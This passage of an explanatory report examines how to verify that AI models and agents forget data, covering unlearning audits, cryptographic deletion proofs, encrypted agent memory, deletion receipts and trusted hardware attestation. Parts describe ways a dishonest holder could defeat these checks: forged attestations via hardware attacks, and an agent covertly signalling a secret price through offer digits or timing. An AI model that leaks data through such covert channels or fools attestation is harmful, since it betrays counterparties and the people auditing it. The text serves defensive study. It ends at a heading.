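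A scoring mistake can also produce a clean result. In one experiment, Saleh and colleagues first recorded no disclosures from two models, Mistral and Phi-3, because the scoring program was looking for the secret in the wrong part of the reply. The secret was present in 77 of Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's 104. Refusals cause a similar problem, and *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) requires that a test distinguish forgetting from indiscriminate refusal. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) calls current audits of language models "superficial" and recommends examining more than behaviour.

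### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent can ask more questions than a human auditor and adapt them to the answers. In *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), one agent tries to draw private information out of another in conversation. A separate auditor checks for leaks, including both open disclosures and cases in which the questioner learned enough to predict the information.

Adaptive questioning doesn't always help. Saleh and colleagues compared a single direct question with a language model that could ask up to ten questions, chosen from seven templates. The language model recovered 13 percentage points fewer secrets than the single question on one set of cases and 2 points more on another, where the difference was small enough to be chance. Two auditors trained by trial and error did no better than a fixed script. Across all the auditors, 3,081 of 3,088 successful recoveries came on the first question.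 However, these secrets were short codes that a direct question could retrieve, and the templates limited the questioning. An auditor that could write its own questions might do better on a subtler secret.

AI auditors can also raise false alarms. Yao and colleagues ran each test on never-exposed counterparts and kept only the tests that found nothing. They dropped a language model they had tried as a judge of leakage because its false alarm rate was 34%.

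### Dishonest holders and the auditors' reply

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, found that dishonest providers can pass existing checks while keeping information from data they claim to have removed.

Auditors reply that tests still detect error and neglect, which honest companies also want to find. Sommer and colleagues suggest that companies plant markers themselves to find bugs in their own deletion systems. Repeated testing also limits how a dishonest company can use a hidden copy. If any customer might be a tester, the company has to keep the copy from visibly affecting any product that customers can question, which removes some of the reason for keeping it.

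For this to work, companies need to know that someone may test them. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models the choices made by an auditor and a company that must unlearn data. It finds that disclosed audits are more cost-effective than undisclosed ones and leave both sides better off. A regulator could announce its audits and still send the questions anonymously, as the marker test requires.

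## The view that the holder should prove it carried out the deletion

A company that expects questions can prepare its answers, so cryptographers would rather check what the company did. The company agrees to a deletion procedure in advance and later proves that it followed that procedure. Because the proof is about the training history, it avoids the problem that two histories can produce the same weights.

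### Commitments and succinct proofs

The system that Eisenhofer and colleagues built for trained models relies on two cryptographic tools, commitments and succinct proofs.

A commitment fixes data without revealing it. A hash function turns any file into a short string, called a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If the buyer's company publishes the hash of its training data today, it can't substitute other data next month, because the substitute would have a different hash. The hash hides the data only if there are too many possible inputs to try. Someone who saw the hash of a price and knew it was one of 50 multiples of $100 could hash all 50 and find the match. Mixing a long random number into the input prevents this.

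A succinct proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly, and checking it can take much less work than repeating the computation. The company writes the computation as a large set of small equations. For example, the one-weight model from earlier starts at 10 and trains on minimums of 12 and 16, which average 14. One equation requires that ten times the change in the weight equal the batch's average minus the old weight, which here is $10 \times 0.4 = 14 - 10$. Other equations require 12 and 16 to match the published hash. The proof convinces the checker that the company knows numbers that satisfy every equation, without revealing them.

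A short proof can cover millions of equations because two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ have the same value at no more than $d$ points. In outline, the company encodes its numbers as polynomials, and the checker tests them at a random point. A single wrong number changes the values at almost every point. If the degree is 8 million and there are $2^{252}$ points to choose from, a false claim passes with a probability below $2^{-229}$.

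### Proving that a model unlearned a record

The company and its users first agree on how the company will train the model and how it will remove records. The protocol then works as follows:

1. The company publishes hashes of its starting model and of two empty lists, one for training records and one for removed records.
2. Users contribute data and the company trains on it. It publishes new hashes, with a proof that the agreed training procedure produced the new model from the listed records.
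3. A user asks for a deletion. The company moves the record from the training list to the removal list, runs the agreed unlearning procedure, and proves that it did both.
4. The company shows the user that the record is on the removal list. Its proofs also establish that the two lists have nothing in common, so the record can't be on the training list.
5. Each later update needs a new proof that no removed record has returned to the training list.

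The removal list is a hash chain, in which each hash combines the previous one with the next record. The user can start from their own record, recompute the rest of the chain and compare the result with the published hash. If the company had left the record out, the hashes would differ.

All this has to begin before the user hands over any data. A proof that the company removed a record from a model means little if nobody established that the model had learned from the listed data. The user also has to keep checking later updates, or trust an auditor to do it. Because the lists identify each record by its owner as well as its content, the company can add the same data back under another name. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that a public log of every added record could help expose this, but a duplicate in the log might also come from an honest second user who has the same data.

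Proving deletion takes a lot of computation even for tiny models. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained their models on 100 artificial records with ten features each, and removed ten of those records in the unlearning tests.

| What the company proves | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training a linear regression | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Removing records from it by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
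| Removing them by subtracting their recorded updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Removing them by training in reverse | 53 s | 20 s |
| Training a neural network with two hidden neurons | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Training a neural network with four hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The largest of these networks has about 50 weights. Another version of the proof system cuts the time needed to check the linear regression's training to one second, but the proof takes about 34 minutes to produce, and the user needs eight minutes of preparation the first time.

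Methods of removing records that need less computation are also less thorough. Suppose the one-weight model trains on a minimum of 12 and then on a minimum of 15. The first step moves the weight from 10 to 10.2, and the second moves it to 10.68. To remove the 12, the company subtracts the 0.2 that the first step added, which leaves 10.48. A model that never saw the 12 would have gone from 10 to 10.5. The difference remains because the second step started from a weight that the 12 had already changed. The company can therefore prove that it did the subtraction even though its model doesn't match the never-exposed counterpart.

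A proof of deletion is only as reliable as the procedure the parties agreed on. Tiwary and colleagues describe a method that can produce strong evidence of deletion while the company keeps drafting answers with the original model. They write that such evidence "can be constructed by design". If users accepted this method as the agreed procedure, a company could in principle prove that it had followed every step.

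### Later systems and larger models

*zkUnlearner* keeps the training data fixed and gives each record a hidden value, which is 1 if the record stays and 0 if it is removed. The company multiplies the record's contribution to training by this value. Once the value is 0, it can't return to 1 in a later round. The user therefore doesn't need a growing public list, which would also have shown everyone how many records the company had removed.

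*zkUnlearner* also deals with companies that choose their training batches to imitate the missing record. If one of 1,024 records is removed, a company that picks its own batches of ten can choose from about $3.3 \times 10^{23}$. *zkUnlearner* makes the company draw its batches with random numbers that anyone can verify, which leaves it with 103 batches in each pass through the data. This doesn't help if another seller's record has almost the same effect on the model as the deleted one. The system can detect such a record, but removing it would delete the data of someone who never asked for that.

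For a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs, *zkUnlearner* proves one training step on 50 records in 0.94 seconds. The proof is 192 bytes and takes 0.2 seconds to check. But the proving time grows with the number of steps, and each step takes much longer to prove in larger models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per step for an older image-recognition network. *ReplayAudit* (2026) cites 122 to 249 seconds per step for fine-tuning a language model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours.

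One response is to prove less than full retraining. *ZK-APEX* (2025) does this for models that users have personalised with their own data, by proving an approximate unlearning procedure. Liang and colleagues skip the training altogether and prove something about the finished model:

1. The company commits to the model's weights.
2. The auditor chooses some text, which the company couldn't have known when it made the commitment.
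3. The company proves what probability the committed model assigns to that text.

This takes 41 to 59 seconds for the main operations of a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. At 13 billion weights it takes 131 seconds, and the auditor can check the result in under half a second. An auditor testing for forgetting would get the probabilities that membership inference needs, and the company couldn't falsify them or withhold them on the grounds that its weights are secret. This wouldn't make the inference any stronger, though, and even the tests by Banaei and colleagues missed most of the documents the model had seen once.

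A company could also prove that it deleted the data from one model and then serve its customers another. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of unlearning include no way to check which model users get. Other systems can prove that an answer came from a model the company has committed to, but the company would have to produce a proof for every answer a user wanted to check.

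### Linera: destroying the key to a memory and everything made from it

Agents' promises to forget mainly concern external memory, where backups and memories derived from a message can remain after the agent deletes the message itself. In the car sale, the buyer's agent might include the $12,000 figure in a summary that evening, then use the summary a week later to write a plan for reopening the talks.

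Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, address this with a system called Linera. It encrypts every memory and makes the key to each derived memory depend on the keys to its parents, the memories from which the agent wrote it. Let $S$ be the store's secret and $F(S, t)$ a value that the store computes from that secret and a memory's public tag $t$. An original message $o$ has the key $k_o = F(S, t_o)$. A memory $d$ that the agent wrote from parents $p_1, \dots, p_m$ has the key

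$$k_d = H\big(k_{p_1}, \dots, k_{p_m}, F(S, t_d)\big),$$

where $H$ is a hash-based function that nobody can run backwards. Without the key to the seller's message, the store can't compute the key to the summary, and without that it can't compute the key to the plan. It doesn't have to find either of them, or the copies in the backup.

The store has to lose the ability to compute one key but still be able to compute all the others. It uses a tree of secret numbers, in which each number produces two more through a hash function and the numbers at the ends of the branches are the values of $F$. Suppose there are eight tags, each with three binary digits. To forget tag 101, the store deletes the number at the root and keeps three others: one for all the tags that start with 0, one for those that start with 11, and one for 100. These three produce the other seven values, but nobody can compute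 the value for 101 from them. The real tags have 32 digits, so each deletion adds at most 32 numbers to the stored secret.

Linera must also identify each new memory's parents. Its strict rule counts everything in the model's context when it wrote the new memory, even items the model doesn't seem to have used. A looser rule counts only the three items most similar to the new memory.

To test this, Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations. A language model with 7 billion weights turned the conversations into summaries and lists of facts. The researchers then had each system forget the messages containing the secrets, and gave a simulated attacker every file and all the current keys.

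| Method of forgetting | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each memory | 67 |
| Linera with the looser rule | 13 |
| Linera with the strict rule | 0 |

These figures include cases where the attacker learned only what the secret was about, for example that there had been a door code. All 13 recoveries under the looser rule were like this. With separate keys, the attacker could read the exact secret in 60 cases. The encryption worked, but it covered only the original message, and the model had copied the secret into other memories that the attacker could still decrypt.

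### What the strict rule costs

The strict rule also destroys memories that have nothing to do with the secret, because the model happened to have the forgotten message in view when it wrote them. Suppose users ask to forget a random share $p$ of all messages, and the agent made a memory from $f$ of them. The memory survives only if all $f$ messages survive. Each does so with probability $1-p$, so

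$$\Pr[\text{memory survives}] \approx (1-p)^f.$$

If users forget 1% of the messages, a memory made from four of them is lost about 4% of the time ($1 - 0.99^4$), and one made from 130 is lost about 73% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{130}$).

Numbers like 130 are realistic. When the model summarised whole sessions and could read earlier summaries, each memory depended on 181.5 messages on average, and forgetting 1% of the messages destroyed 73.0% of the memories. Putting 181.5 into the formula gives 84%, which is too high because the number of source messages varied and memories with few sources mostly survived. Applying the formula to each memory separately gives 77.2%. When the model instead took notes on four messages at a time, without reading earlier notes, the average fell to 3.8 messages per memory and the loss fell to 3.8% of the memories.

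Losing this much memory makes the agent worse at answering questions. Ameur and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct answer, leaving out questions whose evidence the user had asked the agent to forget. Deleting 1% of the messages lowered the score of the agent with session summaries from 27.8 to 13.8. Having the model rewrite the affected summaries from the surviving messages took 19 minutes and brought the score back to 27.9. The agent that took notes on four messages at a time scored 31.8 before the deletion and 30.7 after it.

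Short notes therefore seem better for an agent that must honour deletion requests, at least when it answers questions about past conversations. They may work less well for a negotiator, because a useful note on the seller's tactics could depend on the whole exchange.

### Deleted text in mem0's history table

Ameur and colleagues also examined mem0, an open-source memory system for agents. They found that when version 2.2.1 deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table. In a small test, they gave mem0 six messages containing three secrets, searched for the memories about those secrets and deleted every match. No live memory mentioned the secrets, but all three were still in mem0's files. In a longer test with 60 messages, mem0 deleted 20 memories and its history table still held six secrets.

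A history table is an ordinary feature, useful for undoing mistakes, and nothing suggests that mem0's developers meant to deceive anyone.

Linera works with mem0 through an adapter that keeps this history off the disk. With the adapter, the attacker found no secrets in the longer test, but only 3 of the 130 memories survived. By default, mem0 shows its model the last ten messages whenever it writes a memory, so forgetting one message also removes many later memories.

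### Deletion receipts

Some memory systems issue a receipt when they delete something. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a receipt that records whether the system can still find the data, not just that the delete command ran. The system keeps each memory's data in a keyword index, a table of dates and an index of embeddings. After deleting a memory, it searches all three again and marks the deletion as complete only if it finds nothing.

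The second search is useful because software can fail to forget without producing any error. Bhardwaj and colleagues found ten mechanisms in their own system that had no effect or no observable effect. One was supposed to make the system forget less-trusted facts sooner. The program called it for every fact, but it looked for a column that was in a different table, so it never did anything.

The receipt carries a seal, which is a hash computed with the installation's secret key. If someone alters the receipt without the key, the seal will no longer match. But the buyer's company has the key, so it could seal a false receipt. The seller's agent can't check even a genuine receipt unless it also gets the key. A digital signature would let outsiders confirm who issued the receipt, but they would still have to trust the search behind it.

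SuperLocalMemory also keeps a log in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so that later changes show up. When a user asks it to erase a whole profile, it logs the request before deleting anything. But the log is on the same machine as the data, and Bhardwaj and colleagues don't treat it as evidence for outsiders. Whoever controls the machine could rewrite the chain undetected unless someone else had kept a copy of the latest hash.

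The receipts don't cover backups or other machines that have received the data. They can also miss a storage location that nobody registered. A similar receipt for mem0 that covered only its live memories would have been accurate in the test above, even though all three secrets were still in the files.

### Who can rely on each method

These methods protect against different people, and a checker outside the company can use only some of them.

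| Method | What it shows | Who can check it | Whom it works against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of unlearning | The company ran the agreed procedure on the committed model and data | Any user or auditor who has the published hashes | A company that skips the procedure or gets it wrong |
| Proof about a finished model | The committed model assigns a stated probability to a text | The auditor who chose the text | A company that misreports its model's behaviour |
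| Linera | Nobody can read the stored memories without the old keys | Whoever runs the store and knows that the old keys are gone | Someone who obtains the files and current keys later |
| Deletion receipt | A search of certain stores found nothing | Someone with the installation's key | Software faults, and tampering by people without the key |

None of them works against a holder that copied the text first. *zkUnlearner* acknowledges that a company with direct access to the data can always secretly pass it to someone else. Linera's security proof assumes that the attacker never saw the store's secret before the deletion. Ameur and colleagues write that an operator can show that "no key exists, anywhere" for a forgotten message, but their proof doesn't establish this, because an operator that saved yesterday's version of the secret can still decrypt everything the store has forgotten since.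 An honest company could do this by accident if its nightly backup includes the file with the secret.

Linera is more useful to an honest company that worries about who might later get its data. Once the company has destroyed the key, a thief who steals its server can't recover the seller's minimum, and neither can a new owner or a court that orders the company to hand over everything it has. The protection covers only the message the company chose to forget and what the agent made from it, so if the seller mentioned the figure again in another message, that message stays readable.

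A month after naming its price, the seller's agent could ask the buyer's company whether it uses Linera and receive a truthful yes. The agent would still have to take the company's word that no older copy of the secret exists. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping the secret in a hardware security module, a device built to guard keys. The seller's agent would then need evidence of what that device had done, which attestation is meant to provide.

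## The view that secrets should be opened only inside sealed hardware

A company that has read a secret can copy it before deleting it, so supporters of sealed hardware would never let the company read it. In the car sale, both agents would run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the seller's agent would reveal its $12,000 minimum only there. The buyer's company would learn whether the agents had reached a deal, and at what price. If they hadn't, the TEE would erase the session without the company ever seeing the minimum.

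The hoarder in the copying argument could write the figure to a private disk because it controlled the program that read the figure. With a TEE, the seller's agent can insist on a program that doesn't save anything.

### How attestation works

Cloud companies run many customers' programs on one server, each in its own virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. Software called a hypervisor manages these machines and can normally read all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two widely used TEEs, encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has.

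Large language models usually run on graphics chips (GPUs), and Nvidia has extended the same protection to its own. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Blackwell chips this covers prompts, replies, weights and cached intermediate results, including while they travel between chips. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a slowdown from this protection of less than 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

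Encryption alone doesn't tell the seller's agent which program will read its price. Attestation is meant to do that, in five steps:

1. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement. Changing the program changes the measurement.
2. The seller's agent sends a challenge, a long random number that nobody has used before.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the challenge, the version of the chip's own software, and a public key that the program has just generated. The chip's manufacturer has certified the signing key.
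4. The seller's agent checks the certificate and signature, which show that the chip is genuine, and the challenge, which shows that the report is new. It then compares the measurement with the hash of published code that someone it trusts has read.
5. If everything matches, the seller's agent encrypts the $12,000 figure with the program's public key and sends it.

A program that also uses a GPU needs a second report from the GPU. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the TEE used, an up-to-date list of approved programs, and trust in the manufacturer.

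The last step is hard to get right. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can silently divert the connection, so that a client checks a genuine server and then encrypts its data for a compromised one. They tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affects products including Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

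### Arrow's paradox and the NDAI mechanism

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out a problem with selling information. A buyer wants to inspect it before paying, but a buyer who has inspected it already has it. Schlegel and Sun describe a defector who offers to sell the KGB a list of American agents. They imagine a pill that erases a chosen memory. The KGB would check the names before paying, then take the pill if it decided not to buy. It could also make the defector take the pill after a sale, so that nobody else could buy the same list.

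Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, replace the pill with a TEE. Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with an investor's backing and $400,000 if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, the investor could take any idea the inventor revealed and pay nothing, so the inventor reveals nothing and makes $400,000. With a TEE, they proceed as follows:

1. Both agree to send agents into the TEE. If either refuses, they are back where they started.
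2. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives the other agent the invention.
3. Inside the TEE, the inventor's agent reveals the invention and the two agents bargain over a price.
4. Each agent signals that it accepts or that it is leaving.
5. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either leaves, or the agreed time runs out, it deletes the session.

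Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from the deal equally. The gain here is $600,000, so the inventor receives $700,000 and the investor keeps $300,000. In general, if the inventor alone could realise a share $\alpha$ of the invention's value, the price is $(1+\alpha)/2$ of that value. Both do better than they would without the TEE, so both have a reason to use it.

The inventor could instead prove selected facts about the invention with the kind of cryptography used to prove deletion. But the investor would have to know which facts to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues describe a buyer who gets proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline and expects a forklift, but receives an elephant. An agent that sees the whole invention inside the TEE wouldn't make this mistake.

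An agent might also make other mistakes, such as offering the wrong price. The inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low, and the investor's budget limits how much its agent can overpay. Suppose inventions are worth anything from nothing to $1 million, with every value equally likely, and the fair price is 60% of the value. If the investor's agent misses that price by a random amount in either direction, the investor expects to lose money once the errors can exceed $400,000. A budget of $600,000 raises that threshold to $600,000. These calculations assume random errors, so they don't cover an agent that someone has tricked into overpaying every time.

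### The forgetful shopkeeper

Schlegel and Sun's shopkeeper, who earns more by credibly forgetting a customer, would also need something like a TEE. The customer values the product at some amount between 0 and 1, the same on both days, and can buy one unit each day. If the shopkeeper remembers, the best plan is to charge 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 on the second day if the customer bought and 0.3 otherwise. A customer who values the product at 0.5 gains nothing by buying on the first day rather than waiting, because buying would raise the second day's price to 0.6.

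| Customer's value | Share of customers | First day | Second day | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 30% | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 30% | Waits | Buys at 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 40% | Buys at 0.3 | Buys at 0.6 | 0.9 |

The average is $0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. A shopkeeper who forgets charges 0.5 on both days, and half of the customers buy twice, so the average is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$.

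A shopkeeper who only pretended to forget could earn still more. Anyone who refused to pay 0.5 on the first day must value the product at less than that, so the shopkeeper could offer them a price of 0.25 on the second day and raise the average to 0.5625. Customers who expected this would hold off buying on the first day, and the shopkeeper would again earn only 0.45. To avoid this, the shopkeeper could run the pricing program in a TEE and let customers' agents check that it keeps no record of them.

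Credible forgetting doesn't necessarily help the person forgotten. In this example, the customer's average benefit (value minus price, over both days) falls from 0.325 to 0.25.

### Services that attest to non-retention

A company that promises zero data retention usually gives customers no way to check. An engineer might turn on extra logging to investigate a fault, and customers would never know. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service designed to make such a promise checkable. The service handles requests too demanding for the AI models on a user's phone or computer, and Apple says it keeps no user data after sending the response.

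The server deletes the data from each request once the request is finished. It has no general-purpose logging, and staff cannot log in to it remotely. It also encrypts its data storage with a random key that it replaces at every restart and never saves, so anything left there becomes unreadable after a restart.

Apple publishes the measurement of every version of the server software in a log from which nobody can remove an entry undetected. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements appear in that log. Apple also promises to release the software itself within 90 days of logging each version, so that outside researchers can look for code that retains data. A version that secretly kept data could therefore handle requests for weeks before anyone outside Apple examined it, though Apple couldn't later deny having run it.

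*PCC* (2024), an analysis by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that Apple can keep its promise only if the service doesn't train models on the data, since training would leave traces of it in the weights.

Apple's original design used its own chips in its own servers. In June 2026, Apple announced a new version of its assistant Siri that uses Nvidia chips and a custom version of Google's Gemini model. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that user data is never stored (Stan, 2026, *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*). Apple's most advanced cloud model runs in Google's data centres, according to Richmond (2026, *Apple Will Run Advanced AI Model on Nvidia GPUs via Google Cloud*). Users of that model have to trust Nvidia's hardware and Google's physical security as well as Apple.

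Google has moved beyond non-retention in its own sealed service. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory that follows users across their devices. This is more useful for an agent, which often needs to remember earlier work. But a user who wants the service to forget something must again rely on a deletion program to find every memory derived from it.

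### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

The operator of a TEE might break into it if the secret inside were valuable enough. Stephenson and colleagues estimate how valuable it would have to be. They divide the secret among several TEE providers so that any $k$ of them can reconstruct it together, and a smaller group learns nothing. If $k$ providers collude to steal a secret worth $\omega$, each gets $\omega/k$. If investigators catch any of them, each pays a penalty $C$.

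Assume that investigators have a probability $p$ of catching each provider, independently of the others. All $k$ then escape with probability $(1-p)^k$. Collusion doesn't pay if each provider's expected gain is no greater than its expected penalty:

$$(1-p)^k\,\frac{\omega}{k} \le \left[1-(1-p)^k\right]C.$$

Multiplying both sides by $k/(1-p)^k$ gives the most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect:

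$$\omega \le C\,\frac{k\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]}{(1-p)^k}.$$

With a 10% chance of catching each provider and a penalty of $10 million, the limits are as follows.

| Providers needed to reconstruct the secret | Chance that all of them escape | Most valuable secret protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $1.11 million |
| 2 | 81% | $4.69 million |
| 3 | 72.9% | $11.15 million |
| 5 | 59.0% | $34.68 million |

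Three providers protect about ten times as much as one, because each colluder gets a smaller share and the group is more likely to include someone who gets caught. The second effect depends on providers being caught independently of one another. If investigators always caught either the whole group or nobody, the chance of detection would stay at 10% and three providers would protect only $3.33 million.

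For the real market, Stephenson and colleagues imagine five cloud companies, any three of which could reconstruct the secret. They guess that the chance of catching each company is 0.5%, but assume that larger conspiracies are easier to detect than they would be if each company were caught independently. They set the penalty at $7.5 billion, roughly what each company would lose if customers abandoned its TEE business. These assumptions give a limit of about $1 billion, compared with about $340 million if detection is independent.

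Dividing a secret works best while nobody is using it. For two agents to discuss an invention, either one TEE must combine the pieces or several must compute on them separately without combining them. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) estimate that such cryptographic methods need 100 to 10,000 times the resources of ordinary computation, which makes them impractical for large language models in conversation. If one TEE combines the pieces, the one-provider limit applies throughout the session.

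### Attacks on the hardware

The estimate also depends on break-ins to a TEE being fairly conspicuous, and recent attacks suggest that they needn't be. Several use an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker inserts between a server's processor and its memory. In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech announced TEE.fail, which reads the encrypted traffic on this connection. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can use it to extract the keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key can sign an attestation for a program that isn't running in a TEE.

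*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer, built from $159 worth of parts, that an attacker can install in minutes. It stops selected data from reaching the memory. The processor can check that the data in memory is properly encrypted but not that it is current, so it keeps using the old version. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to give a virtual machine they controlled the measurement of a trusted one. The hardware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement.

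In the car sale, the buyer's company could use the same trick to run a program that logs everything while attesting to one that erases everything. The seller's agent would complete all its checks and send the $12,000 figure. In TDX's default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could also read another customer's virtual machine and then restore its original state without the victim noticing. If attacks this hard to notice lowered the chance of detection from 10% to 1%, the three-provider limit in the table would fall from $11.15 million to about $0.92 million.

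An attack that suppresses writes is a particular problem for forgetting, because programs often erase data by overwriting it. In principle, an attacker could block the overwrite and leave the old encrypted data in place. Without the key, the attacker would still need a way to make the processor decrypt that data.

The chipmakers don't consider it their job to stop someone who can open the server. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, that it planned no fix because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. Intel took the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel, AMD and Arm had all said the same about an earlier attack called Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues object that TEEs are supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider,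 whose technicians have access to the machines. They also mention tampering during delivery and governments that compel access.

Apple plans for physical attackers. It photographs server components in high resolution before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks when servers reach the data centre. It also hides who sent each request, so that an attacker who breaks into one server can't steer a particular person's data to it.

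Other attacks need no access to the server room. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP, though the attacker has to control the hypervisor and the server's start-up software. The attack corrupts a table that records who owns each part of the memory. Researchers from ETH Zurich used it to read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious virtual machine attest to the measurement of a harmless one. Another attack, *SKYFALL*, reads data left in the processor's cache, and its discoverers used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

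AMD treats these as flaws to fix. It issued some updates in August and planned others for server makers in November and December, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The seller's agent should reject any server whose report shows an outdated version. This helps only against known flaws, and only if the attacker can't forge the report.

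The server's location matters as much as its chip. The buyer's company could attempt any of these attacks itself if it owned the server, but would need an accomplice at the cloud company if it rented one from a large provider. Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding a "proof of cloud", which would guard against physical access.

### What a genuine attestation leaves open

Even on hardware that nobody has attacked, attestation shows only which program started. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes it as proof that the expected program is running unmodified. If that program has a bug that saves a copy of every session, attestation will still succeed, so someone has to read the code and establish that it erases what it should.

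Reading the code isn't enough when the program includes a language model, because the model's behaviour also depends on the text it receives. The buyer's company could give its agent private instructions to mention the seller's minimum in its closing message. A measurement that covers only the software and the model will be the same with or without those instructions. Either the seller's agent must also see a measurement of the instructions, or the program must restrict what can leave the TEE.

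Restricting the output is difficult because the buyer's agent could hide the figure in the last digits of its final offer, or signal it by waiting 12 seconds before ending the session. The safest program would report only "deal" or "no deal", with the price if there was one, and always at a fixed time. Even then, a buyer allowed to start new sessions with different budgets could narrow down the minimum, as it could by asking repeated questions outside the TEE. Schlegel and Sun point to one-time programs, which run once and then delete their secrets. These would keep the buyer from reusing a single disclosure, but the seller's agent would still have to limit how often it made a new disclosure.

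Agents also use outside services. If the buyer's agent asks a website whether $12,000 is reasonable for that car, the website now has the figure and the TEE can't erase it. Forough and colleagues note that stored memories, search systems and other tools often lie wholly or partly outside the sealed hardware. When several agents work together, each may run in a different TEE, and the checker has to verify all of them and the connections between them. No established system yet does this end to end.

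The manufacturer is the one party the checker still has to trust. Anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing keys can certify a fake chip, and a deliberate flaw in a real one could be very hard to find. Someone selling a used car probably won't worry about this, but Schlegel and Sun also imagine hostile countries sending generals to inspect each other's weapons, on the understanding that the generals will forget what they saw. If AI agents did the inspecting in a TEE, neither country would be likely to accept a chip made by the other.

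## The view that limits on storage or quantum physics can certify erasure

The copying argument assumes that the holder can make a copy and has somewhere to keep it. Two lines of research each remove one of these assumptions without sealed hardware. One relies on overwriting all the memory the holder has, and the other on sending the information on single particles, whose state nobody can copy.

### Filling the memory

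Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed the first method for small devices such as wireless sensors, which may carry malware or leftover sensitive data. Suppose the buyer's agent ran on a device with exactly 1,000 bits of memory. The test would work as follows:

1. The seller's agent sends 1,000 random bits, and the device writes them over everything in its memory.
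2. After sending the last bit, the seller's agent asks for all 1,000 back.
3. It accepts only if every bit is correct.

Nobody can compress random bits, so a device that keeps anything old has too little room for the new data. If the seller's minimum is known to be one of 50 multiples of $100, recording it takes six bits. A device that keeps those six bits can store only 994 of the random bits and has to guess the other six, which works one time in 64. In general, a device that keeps $b$ old bits passes with probability at most $2^{-b}$. Malware takes up thousands of bits, so it has no realistic chance of surviving. A price is much shorter, so the seller's agent should repeat the test with new random bits. A device that still has the price would pass three tests in a row only once in 262,144 attempts.

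The program that receives and returns the bits has to stay on the device, so Perito and Tsudik put it in read-only memory, which malware can't alter. The program also needs working memory, and the 200 bytes their version uses are plenty to hide a price in. They suggest including the contents of this working memory in the reply, because the checker can calculate what those contents should be.

On a real sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the random data by radio took about 59 seconds. To avoid sending it all back, the sensor can reply with a checksum, a short value computed from all the data. An ordinary hash would be unsafe, because the sensor could compute it as the data arrived, without storing the data. Perito and Tsudik therefore use a checksum that requires a key, which is the last part of the random data. The sensor can't start the computation until the key arrives, and by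 then it must have stored everything else. Computing the checksum took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on its type.

The sensor can save time by computing the checksum over a random tenth of its memory. In an example with 5,120 blocks of memory, checking 512 of them would have a more than 99% chance of catching malware that occupied 51 blocks. But a price fits in one block, so the same check would have only a 10% chance of catching it.

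### Excluding outside help

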